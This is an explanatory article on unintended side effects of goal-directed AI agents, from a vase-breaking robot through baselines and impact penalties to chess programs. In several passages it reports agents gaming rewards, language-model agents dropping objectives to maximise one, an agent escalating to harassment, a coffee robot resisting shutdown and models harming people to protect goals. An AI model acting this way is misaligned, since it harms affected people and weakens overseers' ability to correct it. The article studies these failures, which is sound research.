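# Unintended side effects of goal-directed AI agents, from chess moves to driving decisions

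## Goals, plans and what a goal leaves out

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Chess programs, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and chatbots with permission to send email are all agents. People set the goal and the agent finds a way to reach it, usually causing side effects, which are changes that are not part of the goal. Most side effects don't matter to anyone. Researchers worry about the harmful ones because an agent can cause them while working exactly as designed.

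The trouble starts with a gap between the stated goal and the intended goal. The *stated goal* is what the agent is given, in words or as a score. The *intended goal* is what the people who set it wanted, including everything they didn't think to say. Someone who tells a robot to move a box across a room also wants it not to scratch the furniture or bump into people. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, treats these wishes as implicit safety constraints on the goal. The agent's behaviour can differ from both the stated and the intended goal. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, therefore distinguishes the task the designer has in mind, the proxy objective the designer writes down so that the system can learn the task, and what the system ends up doing.

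Engineers often write the stated goal as a *reward function*, a rule that gives a number to states of the world, actions or outcomes. The agent then needs a *plan*, which *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines in the standard formal way. The world has a finite set of possible states, the agent has a finite set of actions, and a function δ gives the next state when the agent takes an action. The goal is a set of acceptable end states, S_G. A plan π is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state s₀ into that set, so that δ(s₀, π) ∈ S_G.

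If the goal is "the robot is at the door", then S_G contains all states where the robot is at the door, including some where a nearby vase is broken. Since a plan can end in any state in S_G, it succeeds whether the vase ends up whole or broken.

A *policy* is a plan that covers every situation the agent may meet, so it still has a next move after something unexpected happens. *Optimisation* means searching among possible plans for one that scores highly on the stated goal. A route planner searches when it acts. In reinforcement learning, the search happens beforehand, during training, which adjusts the system by trial and error until its behaviour earns a high reward.

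### A robot, a door and a vase

Suppose a robot earns 20 points for reaching a door and loses 1 point for every step. It can take a 7-step route through the spot where a vase stands or a 9-step route around it. The short route scores 20 − 7 = 13 and the long route scores 20 − 9 = 11, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

The robot's reward function has no term for the vase, so breaking it neither raises nor lowers the reward. The robot takes the shorter route wherever the vase is, so it breaks a vase that stands on that route and leaves one on the longer route intact.

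An obvious repair is to take points away for breaking the vase. Whether this works depends on how many.

| Penalty for the vase | Score of the 7-step route | Score of the 9-step route | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 11 | breaks the vase |
| 1 | 12 | 11 | breaks the vase |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | either route, the scores tie |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | goes around |

If the penalty for breaking the vase is less than 2 points, the agent's score falls but it still takes the same route. If the penalty is more than 2, the agent takes the detour, because the two extra steps lose it only 2 points. The reward for reaching the door doesn't affect this threshold. If the reward were 200 points instead of 20, the routes would score 193 and 191 without a penalty, and the agent would still break the vase.

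The robot weighs the penalty against the extra steps needed to avoid the vase. With a penalty of 3, it goes around the vase when the detour adds two steps. But if the only detour takes 11 steps, that route scores 9 and the short route scores 10, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. A designer who wants the vase safe in every room has to set the penalty higher than the number of steps added by the longest detour the robot will ever face. A penalty that high can keep the robot from going to the door at all. If the penalty is 30 and every route around the vase takes 25 steps, the detour scores −5, the short route scores −17 and standing still scores 0, so the robot stays where it is.

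All of this assumes that somebody thought of the vase in the first place.

### Wiener's warning and the research problem of 2016

The worry is much older than the vase example. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He pointed to the checkers programs of the time, which could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, using tactics that person might not have foreseen.

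Wiener took some of his examples of what might go wrong from stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's tale of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that, as consolation money after machinery kills his son at work. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. His military example is a machine trained on war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants. It may win "on points" while losing everything the country cared about, including national survival.

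Wiener's conclusion applies to machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that we cannot step in before they finish, a condition that people who repeat it often drop. If we use such a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Wiener worried both about giving a machine the wrong purpose and about losing the chance to correct it. The bottle factory he imagined runs for six months after it should have stopped, but it would be only a nuisance if its owner checked it every week.

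In the bottle factory, the machine produces too much of what its owner asked for, whereas in the vase example the robot does what its designer wanted but damages something else along the way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls this second kind of failure a negative side effect, and lists avoiding such effects as one of five practical problems behind accidents in machine learning. The paper separates it from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the stated goal without achieving the intended one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call that behaviour specification gaming.

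"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses the running example of a fictional office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. According to the paper, a reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others, and an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and listing every such harm in advance may not be feasible. On this view, designers should have specified something closer to doing the task subject to common sense about everything else, which is hard to turn into a number.

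Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to treat side effects as a single problem instead of solving them separately for each task. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a method that prevents it in one job might also work in another. They hoped future methods would transfer in this way. Their paper was a research agenda that used an imaginary robot as an example, and it supported its claims about side effects with reasoning, not measurements. It moved the discussion away from superintelligent machines, which they argued one need not invoke, and towards ordinary systems that people could already build and test.

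### In what sense a language-model agent has a goal

The goal of the robot at the door is contained in its reward function. The goals of agents that now write software and book travel are harder to locate. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a paper on value misalignment, defines a language-model agent as one that uses a pretrained language model as its core for reasoning and decisions. The model writes text, some of which is a command to a tool, such as a web browser or a file system. The surrounding software runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model ends its turn. No part of this loop has to compute a score. Instead, the user's request, the instructions of the company and the developer who supply the system, and the habits that the model formed in training serve as the goal.

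The instructions are the easiest part to inspect because some companies publish them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, ranks them by authority: fixed "root" rules, OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context alone can override. When two conflict, the higher one applies. The model may pursue only goals that follow from the applicable instructions, so it may not treat revenue for OpenAI, self-preservation or gathering computing power as ends in themselves. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes even benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

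A request in words leaves out at least as much as a reward function does. In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. An empty desktop satisfies the literal request. The robot has no information about what vases are worth to people, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can usually work out that people want to keep their files. OpenAI therefore instructs its models to follow the spirit of a request as well as its letter. Whether a model acts on what it can work out is still an open question, and depends on its training.

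OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the *Model Spec*, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a habit of this sort in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to reach a goal square in a grid, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another layout with two equally short routes, one of which held a key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time.

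Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. They did not test that explanation directly. In some of its other mistakes, the agent was pursuing its goal but was wrong about where it or the goal was. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map.

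How hard such an agent pushes is a separate matter. A pure maximiser would break the vase for a two-point gain, or for a gain of a hundredth of a point. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score).

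A value of 1 means that the agent used its full ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. Most models could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was the only task, but they often took too few measurements when they also had to build the tower, and most scored below 1. The models dated from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how much effort current agents make. The distinction between ability and effort is still useful. Low effort is only partly reassuring, because an agent that takes too few measurements may also fail to check for vases it could break.

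There is some evidence that language-model agents also respond to goals that nobody set for them. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), agents in a long grid game with unreliable sensors made a welcome trade-off between finishing the game and limiting their steps and penalties, although they never explicitly optimised for efficiency or score.

A maximiser makes the same mistake each time, as the robot does when it breaks the vase on every run. This consistency is where the maximiser picture fits language models worst. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that a language model is not inherently an optimiser and that developers have to train it to act as one. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split the errors into bias (the same mistake each time) and variance (a different mistake each time). Across the 2025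 models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the errors as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure is a proportion, however, so a model can make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them is erratic. Repeating the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test is also only weak evidence that a model has a goal.

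An agent can also neglect objectives it has been explicitly given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) put language models in charge of simple systems over many steps. The models had to keep a renewable resource from running out, hold quantities near a target, or balance several objectives that each had diminishing returns. They often did this competently for a long stretch and clearly understood what the task required. Many then ignored the targets, dropped all but one of the objectives, and pushed that one upwards without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that lost context or incoherence does not explain the pattern, because the failures systematically resembled those of a runaway maximiser. The environments were deliberately simple, so the results do not show how often this happens in real work.

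## What counts as a side effect

Klassen and colleagues turn the definition of a side effect, a change outside the stated goal, into a test a computer can run. They describe the world as a list of facts, each true or false, and compare the list before and after the plan. Any fact that changed is a side effect, unless it became true and was part of the goal.

By this test, the robot that breaks a vase on its way to a door causes two side effects. The vase is broken, and the robot is no longer where it started. The second change counts because the goal didn't mention the starting place, even though the robot had to leave it to reach the door.

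A definition this wide includes unavoidable changes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent can cross a room without breaking a vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Most research concerns a narrower class. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) defines negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. Unlike the list of facts, this definition depends on somebody's wishes, because the effects must be undesired.

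### Failures that resemble side effects

In reward hacking, the agent scores well without doing the task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The arm earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The robot with the vase did reach the door, whereas the arm never stacked anything. One act can cause both kinds of failure. A cleaning robot that sweeps dirt under a rug leaves the room dirty and ruins the rug. Some researchers call both kinds side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, include agents that exploit loopholes in video games.

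Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues a wrong goal that it learned in training. Suppose a robot earns its reward for reaching the door, but in every training room the door is in the east wall. The robot may learn to head east. In a room with a door to the west, it will then cross the floor efficiently and stop at the wrong wall. The reward function was right, but the robot learned the wrong goal from it. The language-model agent that kept collecting a useless key may have had a similar habit.

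Lindner and colleagues distinguish such failures from side effects by asking whether the harm would still occur if an oracle found the best possible plan for the reward function as written. If it would, the harm comes from the reward function. The best plan for the robot with the vase still goes through the vase, because that route earns 13 points and the alternative earns 11. The best plan for the other robot leads to the west door, so its mistake would not occur. The test doesn't separate side effects from reward hacking, since flipping the Lego block is an excellent way to earn the reward as written. It is also hard to apply to a language-model agent, whose goal consists partly of a request and partly of habits from training. If such an agent deletes files that its user wanted, it may be unclear whether the request left something out or the training taught the wrong thing.

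An agent can also do harm because it is bad at its job. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language-model agents become more likely to repeat a tool call after it fails, because the failed call stays in their transcript and they copy it. A perfectly informed agent would not make this mistake. The boundary is less clear when an agent acts sensibly on poor information. Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude system failures, yet their examples include a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook a sleeping woman's hair for dust, and self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls because they had no information that edging forward would scare the birds away. A perfectly informed agent with the same goals would probably have avoided both mistakes.

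Whether harm is a side effect or misuse depends on what the operator wants. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The harassment is a side effect if the operator only wanted to keep customers, but misuse if the operator deployed the agent to harass people. If the operator reads the complaints and leaves the agent running, the case falls somewhere in between.

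Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, is also hard to classify, because the attacker intends harm but the operator doesn't. *Who Owns This Agent?* lists it under unintentional harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) excludes it by limiting its definition of unintended behaviour to unsafe actions that arise from harmless instructions and surroundings.

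In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision that produces it. A self-driving car that speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians causes a side effect that is also an externality. If a robot breaks its owner's vase, the side effect is not an externality, because the loss falls on the person who set the robot to work. When someone tells an agent to play loud music all night, the neighbours suffer an externality that is not a side effect, since the noise is the stated goal. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which they think is what people really care about. That works if the agent itself counts as the decision-maker, because harm to its owner is then an externality too.

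### The choice of baseline

We judge whether an agent caused a change by comparing the world with how it was, or with how it would have been otherwise. The state we compare against is the *baseline*. The list-of-facts test uses the starting state, which works in classical planning because only the agent changes anything there. In most places, though, people move about and food spoils whatever the agent does.

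Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The first is the starting state. The second, *inaction*, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The third, *stepwise inaction*, is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The researchers trained agents in small grid worlds, giving them points for a task and subtracting points for departures from the baseline. They tried several ways of measuring a departure.

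In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone. It does so when the baseline is the starting state, because the vase was whole at the start and breaking it would lose points.

The inaction baseline has the opposite result. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have reached the end of the belt and broken, so after the rescue the agent loses points at every step while the vase is intact. It can stop the losses by putting the vase back on the belt, and it keeps the 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. It occurred with five of their eight ways of measuring a departure, and sometimes with a sixth. An agent with no penalty behaved almost perfectly, so the penalty meant to prevent side effects caused the agent to break the vase.

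A stepwise inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to undo its rescue of the vase. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so an intact vase becomes the baseline. The agent is penalized for the rescue only once.

The starting-state baseline worked for the vase only because people wanted the vase to stay as it was. In another grid world, the belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so under two of the three main measures of change, an agent using the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. The researchers call this *interference*. Neither inaction baseline produced it, because the customer also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

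Stepwise inaction has its own weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent that has to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent receives a penalty for this predicted damage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the baseline now includes a broken vase and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline, the agent's result is compared with a house whose door was never opened, so it has a reason to close the door.

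| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Sushi on the belt | Front door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | rescues it and leaves it alone | takes it from the customer | closes it |
| Inaction since the start | rescues it, then usually puts it back to break | leaves it | closes it |
| Inaction at the latest step | rescues it and leaves it alone | leaves it | leaves it open |

Closing the door is also offsetting, but people want the agent to do it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by what the agent undoes. The agent may close the door because opening it was only a step towards the shop, but it should not let the vase break afterwards, since keeping the vase whole was the reason for taking it off the belt. They consider designing a baseline that respects this difference an unsolved problem.

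Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent safe behaviour, and doing nothing is not safe for an agent driving on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat the baseline as what happens by default, however bad, because an agent doesn't cause what would have happened without it. The second view is better for a definition, and it favours a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start. Oddly, this means that when the agent rescues the vase and then breaks it, the final breakage is not a side effect, because the vase would have broken anyway. It is reward hacking, since the agent collected the reward for a rescue without saving anything.

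Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping is quite drastic for an agent carrying a heavy box.

### Ways of sorting side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort negative side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | a car that misses a road worker's hand signals is at the critical end |
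| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | a car can't avoid puddles if every road to its destination has them |
| Frequency | common or rare | a robot pushing a box dirties rugs often if rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | certain or a matter of chance | a robot slips now and then and scratches a wall |
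| Observability | full, partial or none | the robot's sensors may or may not register the scratch |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or doesn't | seagulls stop a car from arriving, and splashing pedestrians doesn't |

Several of these properties depend on the agent's surroundings as much as on the agent. A robot's side effect can be avoidable in one building but not in the next. The vacuum cleaner's problem with people's hair emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. A robot may also be able to observe a side effect, such as a scratch, without having any information that people dislike it. Most research deals with side effects that don't harm the task, which are also the hardest to notice during design.

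Klassen and colleagues instead sort side effects by how they affect others who use the same place afterwards. Some only change facts. Others put someone's goal out of reach, or leave it within reach but ruin their plan for getting there. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. But it can clean up to three squares as it goes, and with a well-chosen route and some cleaning, only the wood is out of reach. The raccoon still has to find a new way to the fountain, so two of the animals' three original plans fail.

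An AI agent that makes someone's goal unreachable also spoils every plan for reaching it, but an agent can spoil a plan and still leave the goal reachable. Counting both as side effects matters because replanning takes effort, and some people or animals won't manage it.

All of these effects are physical. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) adds effects on what people know or believe. Someone who secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge leaves a housemate with the false belief that it is still there. If a robot puts things in unknown places, people no longer know where to find them. True beliefs can also lead to harm. If a virtual assistant correctly tells its user during a pandemic that the shopping mall is open, the user may go there and become infected.

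The researchers tested these ideas in a small simulated kitchen. A robot cooked a meal with utensils and dishes from two cupboards, and then a person came in who couldn't see into closed cupboards. An ordinary robot saved time by putting everything away in one cupboard. Nothing was damaged or missing, but a person who went to the usual place for the dishes lost 7 points looking for them, and one who checked only a single cupboard never finished the task. In another run, the robot knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the person slipped. In a third, it left a cupboard open, and the person ate expired food they saw inside.

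A robot that considered the person's interests but assumed the person could see everything still caused the slip and the illness. Only a robot whose reward allowed for what the person could and couldn't see avoided all of these losses. It put the utensils and dishes back where they belonged, which lost it 4 points. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, so the experiments show that such side effects can arise and that an agent with a good model of the person can avoid them, but not how the agent could acquire that model, which is the difficult part.

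### Can a definition leave out what people value?

The list of facts doesn't include anyone's preferences, so a side effect can be beneficial. If the robot bumps a tap on its way to the door and stops a leak, that is a side effect in the same sense as the broken vase. This neutral definition causes problems when designers use it to decide what an agent should avoid. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and loses points for every kilogram of waste. One reaction gives off a lot of harmless oxygen and another gives off a smaller amount of something toxic, so the agent loses fewer points for the toxic one. A penalty on all change would also discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it found a free way to do so.

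When an agent foresees and accepts a harm, whether that harm counts as a side effect seems to depend on what the agent was trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

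The same is true of the robot. If the vase were certain to break on the longer route too, that route would still score 11 and the short one 13, so breaking the vase isn't part of the robot's reason for taking the short route.

People can be responsible for harms they cause as side effects. Some legal definitions of intent include the almost certain side effects of what a person sets out to do. In ethics, the doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. But the doctrine has never been a general excuse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The good achieved has to be in proportion to the harm, and plausible versions require people to keep the harm as small as they can.

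Ordinary judgements about intention are a poor basis for a neutral definition. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) had 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who starts a programme purely for profit. The chairman is told that the programme will harm the environment in one version and help it in the other, and in both he says he doesn't care. Of those who read the first version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. The chairman's reasons were the same in both versions, so people's view of the outcome had affected their view of his intention. Ward and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it depends only on how the agent ranks its options.

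The test also separates incidental harm from harm used as a means. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because staying on is a step in its plan. But staying on is still a side effect by the definition at the start of this section, because it is not part of the stated goal. This seems right, since in both cases the goal left out something people wanted. The two kinds of harm call for different precautions, however. A robot loses nothing when someone moves the vase out of the way, whereas guarding the off switch gives the coffee robot a reason to look for another way to stay on.

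An agent can use a harm as a means only after working out that the harm is useful, whereas a robot can break a vase it has not detected. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested models in 94 conflicts between pursuing an assigned goal and avoiding harm. The more of the conflict the models had to discover for themselves, the less often they chose the harmful option. The line between a means and a side effect is not always sharp. Some harms are so closely tied to the means that calling them unintended seems artificial, which philosophers call the problem of closeness.

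The hardest case for a value-free account is an effect that one party welcomes and another suffers. Klassen and colleagues describe a robot that finishes its job still holding a screwdriver, which is convenient for the robot and a nuisance for everyone else who needs one. This is clearly a side effect, but we can't say whether it is a *negative* one without deciding whose interests count and by how much.

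A side effect can be defined without reference to what people value, as a change outside the stated goal that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing, but whether it is harmful depends on what people value. Even the neutral definition requires someone to choose which facts to compare. If those included the position of every speck of dust, each plan would have millions of side effects, so in practice designers list things that people might care about. When Klassen and colleagues score a plan by the goals it blocks, they let the designer give some goals more weight than others. Giving all goals equal weight is also a value judgement, because it counts the raccoon's clean hands as much as the beaver's tree.

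## Chess: why a strong plan can look wrong

A plan can harm people without surprising them. The robot that breaks a vase harms its owner, but anyone who has read its reward function can predict its route. Chess programs usually do the opposite. They win with moves that strong players would take for mistakes, and only the opponent is worse off.

Side effects in chess are harmless because the stated goal and the intended goal are almost the same. The rules define a win exactly, and losing a piece matters only within the game. Chess is therefore good evidence that strong plans can be hard to understand, but not that they do damage.

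### How a program chooses a move

A chess program builds a tree of possible games. It starts from the current position and adds a branch for each legal move, then a branch for each reply, and so on. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies, so one move each produces 400 lines of play. Since the program can't follow every line to the end of the game, it stops at some depth and gives each position there a score that estimates the program's chance of winning.

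The program then works backwards from those scores. On the opponent's turns, it assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. On its own turns, it chooses the move with the highest score. Suppose White can either capture a knight or give up its queen, and Black has two possible replies to each move.

| White's move | White's chance after reply A | White's chance after reply B | Score of the move |
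|---|---|---|---|
| captures a knight | 80% | 35% | 35% |
| gives up the queen | 70% | 60% | 60% |

Capturing the knight turns out well only if Black chooses the wrong reply, so the program gives up its queen.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, searches more selectively. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is likely to win. The program explores the tree of possible moves many times, spending most of its effort on moves that keep scoring well and revising its estimates as it goes. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a line of play leading to the position the program rates most favourably.

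Many chess programs, including Alan Turing's program of 1951, have counted pieces when scoring a position, because the side with more pieces usually wins. But the count only estimates the chance of winning, and a program that looks further ahead may find that the side with fewer pieces wins.

### A queen sacrifice in AlphaZero's analysis

Schut and colleagues give an example from a position in which White is about to make its ninth move. White wants its bishop on the square e3. A grandmaster who studied the position put it there at once, which is a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away. One line of its analysis continues like this:

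| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | bishop to g5 | pawn to h6, attacking the bishop |
| 10 | bishop back to e3 | castles |
| 11 | knight takes knight | pawn takes knight |
| 12 | queen takes pawn | knight to g4, which opens an attack on the queen |
| 13 | pawn takes knight, leaving the queen where it is | bishop takes queen |
| 14 | bishop takes bishop | |

On the scale that beginners learn, a queen is worth 9 points, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. In this line, White has lost a queen and a knight (12 points) and captured two knights, a bishop and a pawn (10 points). White is two points down but has the better position, because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed.

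The apparently pointless trip to g5 makes the sacrifice possible. If White moves the bishop straight to e3, the same position can arise with Black's pawn still on its original square, and then White is lost. A program that only counted pieces after the last capture would find the same two-point deficit in both cases. The grandmaster later called the bishop move clever. Nobody played this line in a game, and Black has other replies, but it shows that AlphaZero values a queen by how much it adds to the chance of winning in that position.

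Schut and colleagues describe getting the best result as a fixed goal, and capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board as instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. Unlike the vase, the queen usually helps the agent reach its goal, so AlphaZero usually has a reason to keep it.

### Forced wins hundreds of moves long

Endgame tablebases give even stranger examples. A tablebase is a database that lists the result of perfect play from every position with a small number of pieces. Computers build it backwards from every checkmate, first finding the positions where White can give mate on the next move, then those where Black can't prevent this, and so on. A second program can check the entries against each other. For example, if a position is three single moves from mate, the best move has to lead to a position two single moves from mate.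 Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

The longest forced win in the endgame tablebases takes 549 moves. In another position, White needs 200 moves to give mate and doesn't move its only pawn until move 119. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote of similar wins that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a player with only a king and a knight could hold out against two bishops from a defensive fortress. Tablebases show that the bishops generally win, although it can take 78 moves.

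A tablebase move is provably as good as any other in the position, so a grandmaster who thinks it throws away the win is wrong. This is stronger evidence that a good move can look wrong than any program's record of victories.

Even a tablebase's goal can leave something out. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Some tablebases are calculated without this rule, so some of their wins would be draws in a tournament. The recommended move can also depend on whether a tablebase counts the moves to checkmate or the moves to the first winning capture, promotion or mate. In one position, a player following the second measure captures a rook and mates on move three, when mate in two was available. The extra move does no harm because the player still wins.

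### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can learn some of what makes these plans work. Schut and colleagues compared the lines that AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for patterns in its neural network that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero find the right move in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed patterns they could describe at least as well using positions from human games.

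Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each pattern. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's calculations | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles | Puzzles shown in all three phases |
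|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. The results still suggest that part of the gap comes from habit, since the grandmasters could often follow an idea once they had seen it. Schut and colleagues suspect that players give too much weight to general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, which AlphaZero never learned as rules.

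### Predicting the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses chess to distinguish predicting a player's moves from predicting who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, he imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. An ordinary player trying to guess either one's next move can only pick the best move they can see, so they make the same guess for both, but they can still expect Kasparov to win.

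Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As an agent gets more intelligent, we become less sure what it will do and more sure of the outcome. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's move, you could play just as well by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must fail to predict some of its moves, at least without a computer's help.

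The Elo rating system puts numbers on the other half of the idea. It predicts a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, from the difference in rating *d* alone:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 400 points above the opponent should score about 0.91. Nothing in the formula refers to a move.

A spectator can confidently predict only the parts of the outcome that are in the player's goal. They can be almost sure that Deep Blue will beat a beginner without having any idea whether it will still have its queen at the end. Likewise, knowing that a capable agent will achieve its stated goal gives us no information about its side effects.

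This makes it hard to check a plan by asking whether it looks sensible. In the first phase of the study by Schut and colleagues, the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in about a quarter of the puzzles. A supervisor who approved only the moves they would have made themselves would have blocked the other three quarters. The researchers had picked difficult positions, so a supervisor would block fewer moves in ordinary games, but difficult positions are where a stronger player is most useful. If the supervisor instead approved every move they didn't understand, they would have no way to catch mistakes among those moves.

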